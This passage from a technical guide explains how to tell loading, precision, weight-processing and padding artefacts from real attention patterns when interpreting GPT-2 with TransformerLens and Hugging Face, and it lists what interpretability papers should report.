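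The trick uses epsilon, the normally tiny constant under the square root. LayerNorm divides by

`√(σ² + ε)`

With `ε` set to 10¹², LayerNorm divides by about one million for every text, and the released weights cancel this by multiplying by one million. According to Apollo Research's *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*, TransformerLens overwrites this `ε` when it loads the model. With the usual value of 10⁻⁵, LayerNorm divides by the actual standard deviation again but still multiplies by one million. At a position with a standard deviation of 4, its output would be 250,000 times too large.

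The published workaround loads the model with `fold_ln=False` and `center_unembed=False`, then sets epsilon back to 10¹² in every LayerNorm, including the final one. Apollo Research also gives a cleaner method that reverses the multiplication by one million and replaces the LayerNorms with functions that return their input unchanged. The final LayerNorm's learned scale and bias must be folded into the unembedding first, or the replacement would discard them.

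Comparing the loss with published figures can reveal a fault of this size. Baroni and colleagues later measured a loss of 2.88 for their LayerNorm-free GPT-2 small on a filtered text collection, against 2.81 for a fine-tuned control with LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm properly therefore raises the loss only slightly, and a much higher loss on similar text would point to a loading error.

### Processing the same weights twice

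A researcher can easily call `enable_compatibility_mode()` twice by rerunning a notebook cell. The TransformerLens developers forbid this because the second call repeats the centring subtractions. In exact arithmetic, though, repeating them should be harmless because the mean being subtracted is already zero. Repeating value-bias folding also has no effect once `b_V` is zero.

Folding LayerNorm a second time could do more damage if the first call left the old scale in place. In the three-number example, it would change the column from (2, 1, 1) to (4, 1, 0.5). A second fold is harmless only if the library has reset the scale to 1 and the bias to 0. Reloading the model avoids this risk. Someone who wants only the old hook names can set `no_processing=True`, which leaves the weights raw.

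### Reported bugs

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists TransformerLens issues up to October 2024. The two entries closest to a weight-processing bug are a change that lets `fold_value_biases` handle a model spread over several GPUs and a report that the logits of Google's Gemma 2 don't match Hugging Face's. Neither title describes an error in GPT-2's processed weights.

GPT-2 also gets more testing than most models. The TransformerLens developers keep test versions of it with raw weights, with full processing, and with the old hook names but no processing. The benchmarks in `transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing` apply each processing step alone and in combination, so that a developer can find which step causes a discrepancy.

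Mixtral sends each token to a few of several specialised subnetworks, and a tiny rounding error can change which ones it selects. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends skipping weight processing or using higher precision to reduce these errors. GPT-2 sends every token through the same layers, so rounding can't change a token's route.

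## How can a researcher tell an artefact from a real pattern?

An artefact comes from a choice in loading, tokenising or recording, so it should change when a researcher changes only that choice. Before testing, it helps to express the anomaly as a number, such as "this head puts 70% of its attention on the first word", because two attention plots can look alike even when their numbers differ.

### The same tokens in both libraries

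The first test removes differences in the input. The researcher tokenises the text once and passes the ids to both models, each in 32-bit precision with the eager attention routine and no dropout:

`ids = bridge.to_tokens(text)`

`logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(ids)`

`out = hf_model(ids, output_attentions=True)`

The log-probabilities (`logits.log_softmax(-1)`) and the attention patterns should each be the same at every position with and without weight processing. Log-probabilities are a better choice than logits because centring the unembedding changes the logits but not the log-probabilities.

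In their debugging guide, the TransformerLens developers recommend starting with a single token, then trying five to ten, then a longer text. They find that most faults in their adapters show up with one token. But a single token can attend only to itself, so anyone studying attention also needs the longer texts.

If the models disagree by more than rounding error, at least one of them isn't running GPT-2 as intended. The researcher should find the first layer where the residual streams differ and fix the fault before interpreting anything. If the models agree, and an anomaly that had appeared in only one library now appears in both or neither, the tokens caused the original difference. An anomaly that appears in both libraries before and during this test doesn't depend on the choice of library, but both models could still be receiving the same faulty input.

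### How large can a rounding difference be?

A computer stores numbers to about 7 decimal digits in 32-bit precision and 16 in 64-bit, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026). The order of operations therefore affects the result. In 32-bit precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in the first step. Subtracting first gives 1. Two correct implementations of GPT-2 can produce slightly different outputs for this reason.

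The TransformerLens guide gives typical sizes for the largest difference between a bridge and Hugging Face:

| Precision and attention routine | Largest difference to expect |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, eager | Below 0.00005, and suspicious from 0.0001 |
| 32-bit, sdpa | Below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, eager | Below 0.01 |

Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but with far fewer digits. These limits are rules of thumb, and a small bug can produce a difference as large as one from rounding. The developers recommend repeating the comparison with both models in 64-bit precision. A difference caused by rounding should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, for example from 0.0003 to roughly 0.000000000003, whereas one caused by a bug should stay about the same size.

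The same test works for comparing raw and processed weights, provided the researcher loads the model in 64-bit before processing it. If the library folds the weights in 32-bit and the researcher converts them to 64-bit afterwards, the rounding errors from folding remain in the weights and look like a bug.

Fixed limits work badly for large activations because the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size:

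| Value near | Gap in 32-bit | Gap in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.00000012 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.00000024 | 0.016 |
| 40 | 0.0000038 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.00024 | 16 |

*The curious case of the bos token* reports that coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at position 0. Bfloat16 cannot represent 3,000 exactly, so the computer stores 2,992 or 3,008. Two correct runs can easily round differently and differ by 16, which is 1,600 times the documented limit. Even in 32-bit precision, adjacent values near 3,000 are more than 0.0001 apart. A test that applies one limit to the whole residual stream may therefore fail at position 0 and pass everywhere else, which could look as though the library mishandled the first token.

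This failure is harmless because an error of 16 in the spike changes the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, and therefore the scale of the other coordinates at that position, by only about 0.5%. The researcher can divide each difference by the size of the value, or check the few massive coordinates separately. The bfloat16 limit of 0.01 is also too strict for many ordinary values, because bfloat16 numbers above 2 are at least 0.016 apart.

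### Switching on the weight processing

Once the libraries agree on the same ids, the researcher can test the weights. This takes three copies of the model, each starting from `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")`:

| Copy | Call after loading | Weights | Hook names and shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | Raw | Bridge |
| Names only | `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` | Raw | `HookedTransformer` |
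| Processed | `enable_compatibility_mode()` | Processed | `HookedTransformer` |

If the anomaly changes between the raw copy and the names-only copy, the cause is how the activations are recorded, for instance a hook that returns a differently shaped tensor. If it changes between the names-only copy and the processed copy, the cause is the weight processing. Log-probabilities and attention patterns should be the same in all three copies, so a change in either indicates a fault, such as a second call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

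To find which transformation matters, the developers suggest switching the flags individually and blaming the first one that introduces a difference. That is a sound way to find a bug in the predictions, which no flag should change. It can miss the cause of a change in the activations, because two flags can act together. Suppose a head's raw value is (0.1, 2), and this includes (0, 0.5) from the original value bias and (0, 1.5) from LayerNorm's bias. The flags then give:

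| Flags switched on | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 2) |
| `fold_ln` | (0.1, 2) |
| `fold_value_biases` | (0.1, 1.5) |
| Both | (0.1, 0) |

The nearly empty value appears only when both flags are on. Four on/off flags have 16 combinations, and GPT-2 small is small enough for a researcher to test them all. Each combination needs a freshly loaded model, according to the TransformerLens compatibility guide.

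An anomaly that depends on a flag may still contain a real pattern. To check, the researcher can measure a quantity that processing does not change, such as the difference between two keys instead of the length of one, or a residual-stream vector after subtracting its mean. The researcher can report the pattern in that form if it remains. A pattern that disappears depended on where the library stores a constant.

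### Changing the input

The remaining tests deliberately change what GPT-2 computes. The results need matching by word, not by position.

A researcher can run the prompt **with and without a BOS token**, which in GPT-2 is the end-of-text token. As with the name in the Claire and Mary prompt, attention that moves from the first word to the added token is due to position 0, while attention that stays on the word probably depends on the word itself. Replacing the BOS token with a full stop again serves as a control.

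A researcher can rerun the prompt with a different first word that has the same number of tokens, so that the later words keep their positions. If the pattern stays the same with several unrelated words, the first word's meaning probably doesn't explain it.

To check whether batching or padding causes an anomaly, a researcher can run the text three ways: alone, in a batch of two identical copies, and in a batch with a longer text that forces padding. The identical copies need no padding, so a change in that run comes from batching itself. A change that appears only in the padded run suggests a wrong attention mask or wrong position numbers. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* describes a diagnostic tool that separates batching effects from padding effects in gradients, and attributes some of the inconsistencies to optimised scaled dot-product attention (SDPA) routines.

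Batching can change logits even when padding is handled correctly. In the forum thread *Why do the value of logits change depending on whether samples are batched or not?*, a Llama 3 user passed one prompt alone, then two and three copies of it, and got different logits. The differences disappeared when the user switched from bfloat16 to 32-bit precision. This suggests that rounding caused them, but the switch also moved part of the model from the GPU to the CPU, so the test did not isolate the effect of precision.

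The massive activation can also be used to check the padding. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* lists GPT-2 among the models where these values occur only on the starting token. The spike in coordinate 447 should therefore appear only on the first token that the mask leaves visible. If it is on a later token, or on none, the position numbers are probably wrong. This check doesn't work for every model. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the first full stop or line break also has massive activations.

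### A head that seems to single out the first word

Suppose a researcher receives an attention plot for this sentence, with no record of the settings that produced it:

"She put the book on the table before she left."

One head in a middle layer puts 70% of its attention on "She" when GPT-2 processes the later " she". It looks as if the head keeps track of who is acting. The head and the percentages are invented, but the plot could have at least three causes:

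- **The attention sink.** Nobody added a BOS token, so "She" was at position 0.
- **The word itself.** The head recognises "She" and would attend to it at other positions.
- **A padding fault.** The sentence did have a BOS token and was in a left-padded batch, but the mask hid the BOS token along with the padding, and the position numbers computed from it put "She" at position 0.

The tests should give these results:

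| Test | If the cause is the sink | If the cause is the word | If the cause is the padding fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ids in both libraries, no BOS token or padding | About 70% on "She" in both | About 70% on "She" in both | About 70% on "She" in both |
| Raw and processed weights | No change | No change | No change |
| Add a BOS token, no padding | Most of the attention moves to the BOS token | Most of it stays on "She" | Most of it moves to the BOS token |
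| Replace "She" with "They", no BOS token | About 70% on "They" | Much less than 70% on "They" | About 70% on "They" |
| Run the ids from the original batch again, without padding | Still on "She" | Still on "She" | Moves to the BOS token |

The library comparison and the processing test are worth running first because a failure in either would make the later results hard to interpret, but neither can distinguish the causes. Adding a BOS token or replacing the word helps show whether the word itself is the cause, as opposed to the other two explanations. Only the last test can distinguish the padding fault from an ordinary sink, because the fault makes "She" the sink. The fault may also be visible in the original plot. If the BOS token receives an attention weight of exactly 0 in all 144 heads, a mask is almost certainly blocking attention to it.

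These outcomes are predictions, but Ran-Milo and colleagues measured something close to the replacement test. Erasing the first token's embedding hardly changed the average attention to position 0, but giving that token the embedding for position 1 almost eliminated that attention. These averages cover many heads, so a particular head could behave differently.

A researcher can repeat both interventions on the doubtful head without editing the weights. Hugging Face's GPT-2 accepts `position_ids`, and for this 11-token sentence the list `[1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10]` gives "She" the second position embedding. It also accepts `inputs_embeds`, so the researcher can pass the token embeddings with the first row set to zero. If the sink is the cause, the attention should drop sharply after the first change and remain after the second. If the word is the cause, the reverse should happen.

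The researcher can also check the other rows of the plot. A sink should attract attention from nearly every later word, including " book" and " table", whereas a head that links the two pronouns should attend to "She" mainly from " she".

Adding a BOS token may give a mixed result. Suppose " she" then gives 55% of its attention to the BOS token and 15% to "She". With ten positions now available, an even spread would give each 10%, so 15% in one sentence is weak evidence. If "She" still got 40%, and "They" in its place got only 5%, the head would probably be responding to the word. Replacing "She" with a name could then show whether the head tracks the subject or only matches repeated pronouns.

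If the tests with and without a BOS token disagree about the word, the test with the BOS token is better evidence. Without it, the word sits at position 0, where the massive activation makes LayerNorm shrink the other coordinates, which hold most of the information about the word. A head that really tracks subjects might therefore fail to detect "She" at position 0 but succeed one position later.

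### What should a paper report?

The researcher in this example had to reconstruct the settings because the plot came without them. A short record would have avoided most of that work:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Software | Versions of TransformerLens, Transformers and PyTorch |
| Model | Checkpoint name and revision |
| Loading | The full loading call and every processing flag |
| Input | The token ids themselves, at least for the examples shown |
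| BOS token | Whether position 0 holds one, and whether averages include it |
| Padding | Side, attention mask and position numbers |
| Precision | Number format, attention routine and any reduced-precision GPU mode |
| Recording | Hook name, layer, and whether it comes before or after LayerNorm |
| Numbering | Whether layers and positions start from 0 or 1 |

`HookedTransformer` and the bridge both work in TransformerLens 3.0 but have different defaults, so the version number alone doesn't identify the weights. The TransformerLens bridge reference documents a `revision` argument to `boot_transformers` that selects a particular commit, so a researcher can easily fix the checkpoint's revision in advance.

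Token ids are more useful than a description of the tokeniser settings because they also show leading spaces and truncation. Padding needs a separate entry because the ids don't show which copies of token 50256 the attention mask hid.

Upgrading Transformers can change a researcher's results even if their own code stays the same. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), which describes a library that gives Hugging Face models uniform layer names, reports that version 4.54 changed what Qwen and Llama layers return, from a tuple (a list of outputs) to a single tensor. This caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. `output[0]` had been the residual stream for the whole batch, but after the change it covered only the first text. Code that averages over everything in `output[0]` can still run and produce a plausible number.

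The nnterp library detected the change on the first day because it tests each model as it loads. It checks output shapes, whether attention weights sum to 1, whether an intervention affects the result, and whether skipping a layer preserves causality. Dumas describes these as sanity checks that can miss subtler bugs. Researchers can add a stronger check by publishing a short list of token ids with the value they recorded from it, so that others can confirm their set-up before repeating the full experiment.
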